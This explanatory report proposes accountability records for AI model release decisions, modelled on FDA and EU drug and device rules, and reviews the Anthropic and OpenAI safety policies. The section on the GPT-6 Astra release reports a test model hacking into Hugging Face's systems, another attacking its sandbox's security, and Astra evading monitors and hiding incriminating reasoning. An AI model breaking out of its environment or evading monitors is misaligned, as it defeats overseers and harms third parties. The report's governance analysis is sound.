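# Accountability records for AI model release decisions, modelled on medical device and pharmaceutical rules

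## What a release decision is and which medical rules could be copied

A release decision is an AI laboratory's decision to move a model to a wider stage of use. The most important of these decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models and sell them as chatbots, coding agents and programming services. Before a release, someone in the company has to judge that the evidence about the model's dangers and defects is good enough. The public learns the outcome and some of the evidence, but seldom who made the judgement, what they knew, or whether a colleague objected.

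Makers of medicines and medical devices make a similar decision whenever they ship a product, and the law has long required them to keep records from which an inspector can reconstruct that decision. AI laboratories could use these rules as a model for a release record, meaning everything a laboratory keeps about one release decision: what it released, the evidence, objections, approvals, exceptions and later changes. Whether this would work depends on what the medical records achieve in practice and on how similar language models are to medical products.

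### From training to general release

A frontier model passes through roughly four stages. The first is training, when the laboratory adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, first on a vast body of text and then on narrower examples and tasks that shape its behaviour. Only a small group of researchers works with the model during training. The second stage is internal use, when staff across the company use the model for their own work, such as writing code or running experiments. In the third stage, limited access, the laboratory lets chosen outsiders use the model, typically safety testers and a few customers under contract. The fourth is general release, when anyone can sign up to use the model or, if the laboratory publishes the weights, download it.

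OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and put it on public sale about seven months later, in March 2023. Before the launch, it had more than fifty outside specialists probe early versions. Microsoft had also been running a version in its Bing search engine for five weeks by then, for users it admitted from a waiting list. OpenAI continued training the model between the early tests and the launch, so the specialists had not examined the exact version that customers later bought.

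After training, a model can move into large-scale internal use, then limited outside access, then general availability. Each move is a separate release decision, which engineers also call promotion, and the evidence that settles one does not settle the next. Internal use doesn't expose outsiders to the model, but it can give an agent of uncertain reliability access to the code and computers the laboratory uses to build its next models, without anyone outside knowing. With limited access, the laboratory takes on users it did not hire, but it knows who they are and can cut them off. At general release, it no longer knows who its users are and has to assume that some will try to do harm, with more ingenuity and more attempts than any test team could manage. If the laboratory publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw the model once thousands of people have copied them.

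A laboratory could therefore sensibly approve a model for its own engineers and refuse it to the public. It also needs to specify the candidate it is approving, which is the exact model version together with its system prompt (the standing instructions that steer it), safeguards and tools. Any of these can differ between internal and public deployments.

### What accountability consists of

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens sought a definition of accountability narrow enough to check against a real arrangement. His definition, now the usual starting point, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum is whoever has standing to question the actor, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or, in some cases, a journalist. The forum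 can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Accountability for a release decision requires an identifiable actor, a body entitled to question that actor, a duty to explain, and a possible consequence. Scholars have disagreed about whether the last is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate already amount to accountability. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is merely providing information on its own terms. The consequence may be informal, and the body asking the questions need not impose it. Ombudsmen, for example, often cannot punish but can still secure redress, and audit offices expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

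Bovens also separates accountability from transparency. Open information helps a forum do its work, but publication alone does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. A system card, the public document in which a laboratory reports a model's tests and safeguards at launch, mostly provides transparency. The laboratory releases it to everyone, largely chooses its contents, and does not have to answer readers' follow-up questions.

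A good release record supplies some of the four parts. It can identify the actor and document what the actor knew at the time, which makes the duty to explain much harder to evade two years later, when memories have faded and half the team has left. It cannot create a body entitled to ask for the explanation, or a consequence for the actor. In medicine, both come from statute, which lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts enter a plant, demand the records and act on them. Copying the records without the inspectors would be easier for a laboratory, but would leave out both of these parts.

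### The main rules and whom they bind

The FDA's best-known regulation on records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11). It dates from March 1997 and sets the conditions under which the agency treats electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper records and handwritten signatures. The current text, in the eCFR's *Part 11* (1997), requires, among other things, secure logs of changes, signatures that show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, and written policies that hold individuals responsible for what they sign. It also requires companies to make their computer systems available for FDA inspection. But Part 11 does not itself require companies to create records. It applies to records that another FDA regulation, which the industry calls the predicate rule, already requires, and to electronic records that companies submit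 to the agency under the main drug and public health statutes. A legislator who copied only Part 11 for AI laboratories would bind nobody, because the laboratories would have no required records for it to apply to.

The main predicate rule for medicines is 21 CFR Part 211. It sets legally enforceable good manufacturing practice (GMP) requirements for makers of finished drugs. A company must keep a production record for every batch, investigate unexplained discrepancies and maintain a quality unit, a department separate from production with authority to approve or reject each batch. Under the US statute, a drug counts as adulterated if its maker breached these practices, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the drug itself, so a defective record can block a sound product.

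The European Union's counterpart to Part 11 is Annex 11 to its GMP guidelines. The edition in force, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), covers every computerised system that a manufacturer uses in GMP work. It is guidance on how to interpret GMP law, so its clauses use "should" where Part 11 uses "shall". It is stricter than Part 11 about who may certify a batch. If a company records batch release on a computer, the system should allow only a Qualified Person (the named professional who must certify each batch in the EU) to certify the batch, and should record who did so.

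Device makers work under a different American rule, 21 CFR Part 820, which since 2 February 2026 has incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management in device companies. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) applies to manufacturers of finished devices intended for commercial distribution, and US law prevails wherever the standard conflicts with it. Two details are relevant to AI. First, a maker whose device is still in clinical investigation is exempt from much of the regulation but not from its design and development requirements, so the record starts well before the product goes on sale. A laboratory's internal use and limited access would fall in that period. Second, the rule bears on candour, because inspectors can now review a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they did not do under the old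 rule. The FDA's answers to manufacturers, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), confirm this authority and add that an ISO certificate does not exempt a company from inspection.

The last text, IEC 62304, is an international standard for the life cycle of medical device software. It is formally voluntary, but the FDA recognises it and manufacturers rely on it when they seek clearance. It sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, from none to death or serious injury, and requires more documentation for the higher classes. Its release step comes close to what an AI laboratory would need. A manufacturer can release software with known defects, but for the higher classes it must list them, evaluate whether they pose an unacceptable risk, and document which version it is releasing and how it built that version.

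### The European drafts on computers and AI

The European rules are being rewritten. From July to October 2025 the Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of national inspectorates, consulted on a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. None of the three is in force yet, so inspectors still apply the 2011 edition of Annex 11. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* described all three as works in progress on 25 November 2026.

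Sabine Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April conference that the drafters had sorted around 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had not yet reviewed them in detail. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) still expected to finish Annex 22 by the end of the year, but according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting, publication has moved to early 2027.

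The draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* would keep a company fully responsible for a system that a vendor or cloud provider runs on its behalf. It would also treat shared user accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. Both provisions protect the first part of accountability, an actor whom an outsider can identify.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would regulate AI that drug makers use in their factories, not how AI companies release models. A manufacturer could use a trained model in critical work, meaning work that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, only if the model is static (it does not keep learning in use) and deterministic (it always returns the same output for the same input). An image classifier that accepts or rejects vials could qualify. The draft would exclude generative AI and large language models from critical work. In less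 critical work, it would make qualified staff responsible for checking those models' outputs.

That exclusion may not last. Many respondents to the consultation wanted a risk-based approach instead of a ban on particular technologies, and the agency convened experts on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to examine such an approach. The workshop page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), lists the questions the agency put to them, including how a company would validate an adaptive model at all, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. European medicines regulators had not settled either question by the summer of 2026.

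### A test for box-ticking

These rules contain dozens of controls, and some would do more for AI than others. A control is box-ticking if its record would look the same whether or not anyone had done the check behind it. Three questions sort the useful controls from the rest:

1. Would the record look different if nobody had done the check?
2. Could the check have changed the decision?
3. Can someone outside the organisation use the record against the interest of those who keep it?

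The questions can be applied to a cleaning log, for example. Operators have to clean a mixing vessel between products because residue from one medicine can contaminate the next. Part 211 requires the person who cleaned the vessel and the person who double-checked the cleaning to each date and sign or initial a log.

The log does badly on the first question. An operator who scrubbed for forty minutes and one who did no cleaning leave the same initials, and so does a checker who signs without looking. The record improves when it includes something that ordinarily only the work would produce, such as a laboratory's measurement of residue on a swab, or the temperature and flow readings from an automatic washing system. People can invent those too, but they then have to make them match the laboratory's own files.

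Signing a record can change behaviour even when the signature doesn't prove that the work was done, because a person who signs falsely takes a personal risk. That risk depends on other evidence that could expose the false signature, such as a swab result or a batch record showing that the vessel was in use when someone was supposedly cleaning it.

The answer to the second question depends on when the log must be completed. If nobody may start the next batch until it is complete, a dirty vessel halts production. If staff fill in the log on Friday for the whole week, the check comes too late to stop a batch. The log does well on the third question because an FDA investigator can demand it, compare it with other records and cite the company for contradictions. A signed cleaning log on its own therefore fails the first question and may pass the other two. Adding a swab result fixes most of the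 weakness.

Honest checking can also fail. Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a drug company whose AI tool proposed risk ratings for deviations, which are recorded departures from an approved procedure or limit. Quality staff approved the ratings one at a time, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared sites and found that one of them never received a rating above medium. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, so its deviations scored low because their descriptions lacked words like "sterile". Some of them should have been rated high risk. The reviewers had done their job, but they could not have caught this kind of error by looking at one rating at a time, because the pattern was only visible across several months. The periodic review found it because the ratings had been kept and could be compared.

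### A batch has a specification and a model does not

The largest difference between the two fields is what the person who signs must decide. Under Part 211, a laboratory tests each batch against written specifications before release, and the company must reject a batch that fails. Aspirin tablets in the United States must contain between 90 and 110 per cent of the amount on the label. For a new drug, the regulator weighs benefits against risks when it approves the product, and the quality unit then decides only whether each batch matches what the regulator approved.

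Nobody has a complete specification for a frontier model. The draft Annex 22 requires that, before testing starts, an expert describes the intended use in detail, including all common and rare variations in the input, and someone approves acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. A company can do that for a camera that inspects vials. But the input to a general-purpose chatbot is anything a person can type or upload, and the model replaces no single process whose performance could set the minimum. Testers can sample only a few thousand of the possible situations. If they did not think to look for a dangerous ability, or did not know how to draw it out, it will not appear in the results as a failed test.

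Drug specifications have gaps too, so the difference is one of degree. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, reached American patients because the standard tests could not distinguish the contaminant from the drug. The FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. Chemists then identified the contaminant and added a test for it, and the heparin specification has been tighter ever since. With AI, each new model has abilities its predecessor lacked, so the list of things to test for keeps changing.

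A laboratory's release decision therefore combines two decisions that medicine keeps separate, the regulator's judgement that a product is acceptable at all and the manufacturer's finding that a particular item conforms. GMP records suit the finding of conformity wherever a laboratory can set a limit in advance, for example on the share of a set of weapons questions that the candidate model answers. The device rules, with their design records and reasoned lists of known defects, are a closer model for the judgement of acceptability. A release record that contained only passed tests would omit why the people in charge thought those tests were enough, which is the judgement an outsider has most reason to examine.

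## How AI laboratories decide on and document releases today

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding on release. Each policy identifies the decision-makers by job title and describes the steps from testing a model to executive approval. In both companies, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues review it, and the chief executive decides, alone or with one other person. The board is then told of the decision or can ask about it. But Anthropic's formal approval applies to a periodic report, while OpenAI's applies to a deployment. The two companies also put different parts of the process in writing.

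### Anthropic: two executives approve a periodic report

The current version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest listed when the company last updated its policy page, on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's main instrument is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks of its current models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them.

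The company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for implementing the policy. These two approve the report and make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment or development plans. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. After approval, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the directors.

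The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after others have made it. However, they must explicitly approve the report if the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. The exception is sensible, since any company in a race can point to its rivals. Its weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people whose decision would otherwise stand has a say in whether it must go to the board.

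Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. The 30 days run from that determination, so staff may have been using the model for some time before the public hears of it.

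A release that falls between two reports still needs approval, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments. The policy does not specify what form that approval takes or require Anthropic to publish it. The equivalent for a drug company would be having a thorough file on the product but no signed certificate for the batch.

Anthropic partly makes up for this by reviewing past decisions. In each Risk Report, it must revisit its decisions since the last report to put a covered model into internal use, explain how it made them, and consider whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This resembles the periodic review that exposed the skewed risk ratings at the packaging site, which also compared past judgements with later evidence. The policy does not require an equivalent review of public releases.

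The two executives, the board and the trust all receive the internal comments on a Risk Report, but Anthropic is not required to include them in the public version. The drafters may also use the comments to improve the report. This is good editing, but when a comment corrects an error, the public sees only the revised text and is not told that the first draft was wrong.

Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy through a separate channel, anonymously if they wish. They can choose a recipient who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company must investigate, document its findings and update the board every quarter. The channel is for breaches, so it does not cover an engineer's concern that the executives followed every step but still reached the wrong conclusion.

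The public version of a Risk Report may omit material for legal, intellectual property, public safety or privacy reasons. Anthropic must disclose that each omission exists and tries to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and other staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. Until July 2026, the policy promised all of these staff the full text. These employees provide some check, because they can compare their version with the public one and complain if the public one misleads.

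Anthropic requires outside review in only two cases. One is when the trust requests it. The other is when a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report on it leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they currently comment after the executives have approved it. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment and wants to move the review earlier.

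According to its contents list, the redacted August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misaligned AI that argues through eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chapter also covers the argument's limitations, the review that precedes internal deployment, and a critique of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Outsiders can dispute such an argument claim by claim. But the contents list refers to one model as "Model 2", alongside the product name Mythos 5. A placeholder may be reasonable for an unreleased system, but outsiders cannot match the analysis to a product unless Anthropic later discloses which model the placeholder refers to.

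Anthropic has sometimes published its own deviations. In the history on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls that it found in 2024 when it reviewed its first year under the policy:

- It completed one round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
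- Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for.

The company judged that all four cases posed minimal risk. In three of them, its remedy included changing the policy, for example by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. From the account, an outsider can learn what went wrong, how the company explained it and how the company remedied it, but not who allowed the late evaluation or whether anyone objected.

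According to the same page, Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. Test scores alone could not settle whether the model had crossed it, and Anthropic added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

A laboratory can also decide against release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The policy allows this but does not require a separate document for it. A later investigator would want a record of the pause as much as of a release, because whoever ends the pause will have to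 judge whether the reasons for it still apply.

### OpenAI: a committee advises and the chief executive decides

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) ties the review to deployments. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents used only internally if they substantially extend what AI can do. It also covers significant changes to an existing model's deployment, such as publishing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer apply.

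The review starts with automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report. They also write a Safeguards Report, which should list the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, what risk remains and any notable limits of the information.

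The framework does not name the team that writes either report. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outsider cannot tell from the framework whether the evidence now comes from different people.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. It cannot refuse deployment, and under the framework it has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints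 the group's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It makes no matching promise in the framework for the executive who accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. If the group advised against a release and the chief executive went ahead, the promised record would contain the group's advice but not necessarily the chief executive's decision or reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and could notice if the company's actions didn't match them. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes its "reasoning for the deployment decision", which it may redact or summarise.

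A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly fills this gap. It describes how the company meets Californian and European legal duties on frontier models. OpenAI commits to documenting a justification whenever it finds the remaining risk acceptable, and to including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

A record of those conditions would let an outsider check later whether a decision still held, without working out whether it was wise at the time. For example, a laboratory might justify a release because its monitoring catches nearly all misuse, and record that the justification would lapse if the monitor missed more than one attack in twenty. Anyone with that record and a later test result could tell whether the laboratory should have reopened the decision. They could not tell this from a condition that said only that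 circumstances might change. The framework does not specify how precise the conditions must be, and it commits OpenAI to documenting the justification but not to publishing it in full.

The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's newer framework includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The newer framework refers readers to the older document for who makes decisions, but it names the legal entities responsible for compliance. These are OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and, in the EU, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee these risks for European purposes. A regulator would therefore know which company to contact, but not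 which person made a given decision.

OpenAI also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and that its own safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. It must also acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic instead requires approval from its board and the trust. This requirement can stop a release, which OpenAI's disclosure requirement cannot, but it does not guarantee that outsiders find out.

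### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply these rules to a model that reached the Critical level. The trouble began when, during testing, a different, unreleased OpenAI model broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks.

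OpenAI's evaluation of its next model, Astra, found large advances in programming and hacking. By 10 August the company had concluded it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary. The same day it announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. It had also made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20 per cent more computing. Constantin reported that the monitoring had covered all use of Astra with tools since 7 August.

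OpenAI announced the decision on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It gave a good deal of evidence for the first finding. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

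For the second finding, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, gave models a very hard hacking task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI resumed the large training run it had paused on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. It planned to limit access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

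This is a fairly full account of what the company knew, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds less favourable evidence. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. This was a serious finding because monitoring was one of the safeguards on which the release depended. OpenAI replied in the card's overview that the results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But neither the overview nor *Path to Astra* identifies who accepted this reply, or whether any member of the Safety Advisory Group did not.

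The missing name matters more because the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That edition gives example safeguards only for the High level, and in it OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. That update was still under way on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient. In between, it had continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger runs. OpenAI may have specified a Critical standard by then and so complied with the rule, or its leadership may have accepted a departure from it. *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards in detail but does not make clear which happened, and it uses "we" throughout. Under the framework, the person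 who decided was either the chief executive or a delegate.

OpenAI's account of the earlier decision to let its own staff use Astra widely is shorter. The system card's section on internal deployment describes new alignment tests that a model had to pass first, a period of restricted use before Astra became broadly available as a coding agent, and monitors that alert people who can stop the work. It doesn't include the date of the move to broad use or the name of anyone who approved it.

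The card does have a dated change log, with six entries between 9 and 29 September. In one, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly. The entry gives the reason for the change but not the old scores or the name of the person who changed them. In another, dated 9 September, OpenAI clarified how the test modelled on the Hugging Face incident related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI published this qualification six days after the release, and the log does not show whether the people who approved the release had known of it.

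Since then, OpenAI has brought in assessors from four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. It announced this in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published similar policies in 2025, with less detail about who decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls for a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches certain dangerous capability levels. An internal governance body must find the argument adequate before general release. That edition also extended the review to some large-scale internal use, the stage that outsiders see least.

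Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 leaves the release decision to "a leadership team", which can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigns responsibility for particular risks to internal "risk owners". Both companies have released stronger models since, so these editions describe how they divided the work in 2025 and may not match their current rules.

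### What an outsider can and cannot learn

Anthropic and OpenAI explain the reasons for their release decisions at length, and both have published findings that count against their own models. They disclose much less about internal disagreement. If a minority of reviewers were overruled, neither company's policy would require it to publish anything different from what it would publish after a unanimous review. By the first question of the box-ticking test, the public documents are therefore weak evidence that the internal review had any effect on the decision.

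There are reasons to keep some of this private. Reviewers may speak more freely if they don't expect to read their objections in the press, and people who approve a controversial model may face harassment. Both companies keep fuller records internally than they publish, and a regulator or court with access to them might learn much more. The table compares only what someone without that access can learn from the policies and public documents discussed above.

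| What an outsider might ask | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, by role. The policy does not require a published approval for each release. | The chief executive or a delegate, by role. *Path to Astra* does not identify which of them approved Astra. |
| When? | The dates of each Risk Report and launch, but not necessarily the date of approval. | The dates of public statements and of the launch. *Path to Astra* gives no date for the leadership's approval. |
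| Which exact candidate? | A product name or a placeholder such as "Model 2". One analysis may cover several similar models. | A product name, with notes on some of the configurations tested. |
| Who objected? | Internal comments go to the executives, the board and the trust. The policy does not require their publication. | OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning internally, and staff can request a summary of its recommendation. The framework does not require publication of dissent. |
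| Did anyone override a rule or an objection? | Risk Reports must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described earlier, but not decisions taken against internal advice. | Leadership can reject the group's advice or act without it, and has not promised to disclose when it does. |
| Why did they go ahead? | A published explanation of risks and benefits, with redactions marked. | Published reasoning, which OpenAI may redact or summarise. The justification with its conditions may stay internal. |

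## Fixing the candidate and the pass criteria before testing

A release record should begin by identifying the exact candidate and the results that would count against it. Nobody can later match the evidence to the product unless the record identifies the candidate, and without written criteria, staff can decide what is good enough after they have seen the scores. Medical manufacturers have to settle both before they ship, and an AI laboratory could copy much of their method.

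### The release steps for medical software

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, lists a few steps that a manufacturer must complete before releasing a version. OpenRegulatory, which publishes guides and templates for makers of medical software, sums them up as "ensure that all stuff is done". The steps can be adapted fairly easily to AI models.

| Release step | What an AI laboratory would record |
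|---|---|
| Complete verification | Every planned test, its result and the version it ran on |
| List and evaluate known defects | Known jailbreaks, failures and unwanted behaviours, each with a reason for accepting it |
| Identify the version | A hash (digital fingerprint) of the weights, the system prompt, the safeguard settings, and the tools the model can use |
| Document the build | The training stages, data, code and settings that produced the weights |
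| Archive the files | A stored copy of everything an investigator would need to run the candidate again |

The list of defects would probably add most to current practice. A language model's defects are often rates, such as the 8.5 per cent of prohibited requests that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. In a release record, that figure would have its own entry with the laboratory's reason for accepting it, for example that another safeguard would catch most of those requests. Someone could later compare that reason with what happened after launch.

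Archiving matters more for a model than for ordinary software, which an engineer can usually rebuild from its source code. Repeating a frontier training run would be very expensive and would not produce exactly the same weights. Unless the laboratory keeps the weights, an investigator cannot repeat a disputed test.

These steps can also turn into box-ticking. A release checklist from OpenRegulatory, offered as roughly the minimum for complying with the standard, has columns for "Yes", "No" and "Comment". One row covers whether the company has evaluated all relevant risks, but a tick there doesn't show how much analysis was done, if any. The row becomes useful if it references the analysis and if each test result identifies the version tested.

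### Tying the tested version to the shipped one

A cryptographic hash identifies a candidate much more precisely than a product name, which a laboratory may use for several versions. The hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. Anyone who has the file can compute the hash again and check that it matches the original.

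The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for doing this with whole models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A program computes a hash for every file in a bundle, which can include the weights, configuration files and training data, and signs a list of the hashes with a private key that only the publisher holds. A recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If any file has changed since the publisher signed, the check fails. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing and checking models, and NVIDIA already signs model versions in the OpenSSF format.

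A laboratory could sign its candidate as a single bundle before testing starts. The bundle should include the system prompt, safeguard settings and tool permissions as well as the weights. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that what a frontier system can do depends on its prompts, tools and surroundings. The testing software would then attach the bundle's hash to each result, and the deployment system would block any bundle with a different hash.

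This control does well on all three questions of the box-ticking test. Testing a different version leaves a different hash, a mismatch can stop the launch, and an inspector with access to the archive can repeat the comparison. It also takes little effort. But a valid signature shows only who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, so the attached tests may still have been poor.

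Customers of a hosted model never receive the files, so they cannot check the hash. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif warns that providers can substitute weaker models without telling customers. The draft proposes signed statements that identify the model running on a particular service, and signatures on individual outputs. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. For now, only an inspector with access to a company's servers could establish which model it is serving.

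The tested and shipped versions can also differ for good reasons. Laboratories often store weights at lower numerical precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash and sometimes the behaviour. Testers may remove a model's safeguards to find out what it could do if someone bypassed them. The record should give the hash of each version and explain what the test results imply for the shipped version.

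### When the tests ran on an earlier checkpoint

Thorough tests of a model can take weeks, and training often continues in the meantime, as it did with GPT-4. OpenRegulatory advises device makers to make sure all their tests ran on the version they are about to release. A laboratory that followed this advice strictly would have to freeze one checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) as the candidate and run every test on it, which would delay each launch by the length of the slowest test.

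A less demanding rule would let the laboratory use earlier results if it records which checkpoint produced each one, what training followed, and why the result should still hold. If an early checkpoint could already plan a serious cyberattack, the finished model probably can too, but an early failure is much weaker evidence that the model will still fail after several more weeks of training. Refusal rates can rise or fall with further training. The laboratory should therefore repeat the tests whose earlier results were reassuring, at least where the release depends on them.

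European device makers face a similar judgement when they update software. If a change is "significant", they must wait for approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies devices. OpenRegulatory warns that auditors differ widely on what counts as significant. AI laboratories usually make this judgement about a checkpoint on their own, so their written reasons may be all an outsider can examine later.

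### Judging the remaining risks together

A laboratory could complete every step in IEC 62304 and still have a product that should not be released, because the standard excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software (IEC, 2006). To judge safety more broadly, manufacturers use ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. BSI, the British standards body, publishes a guide to ISO 14971 by Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group that revised the standard.

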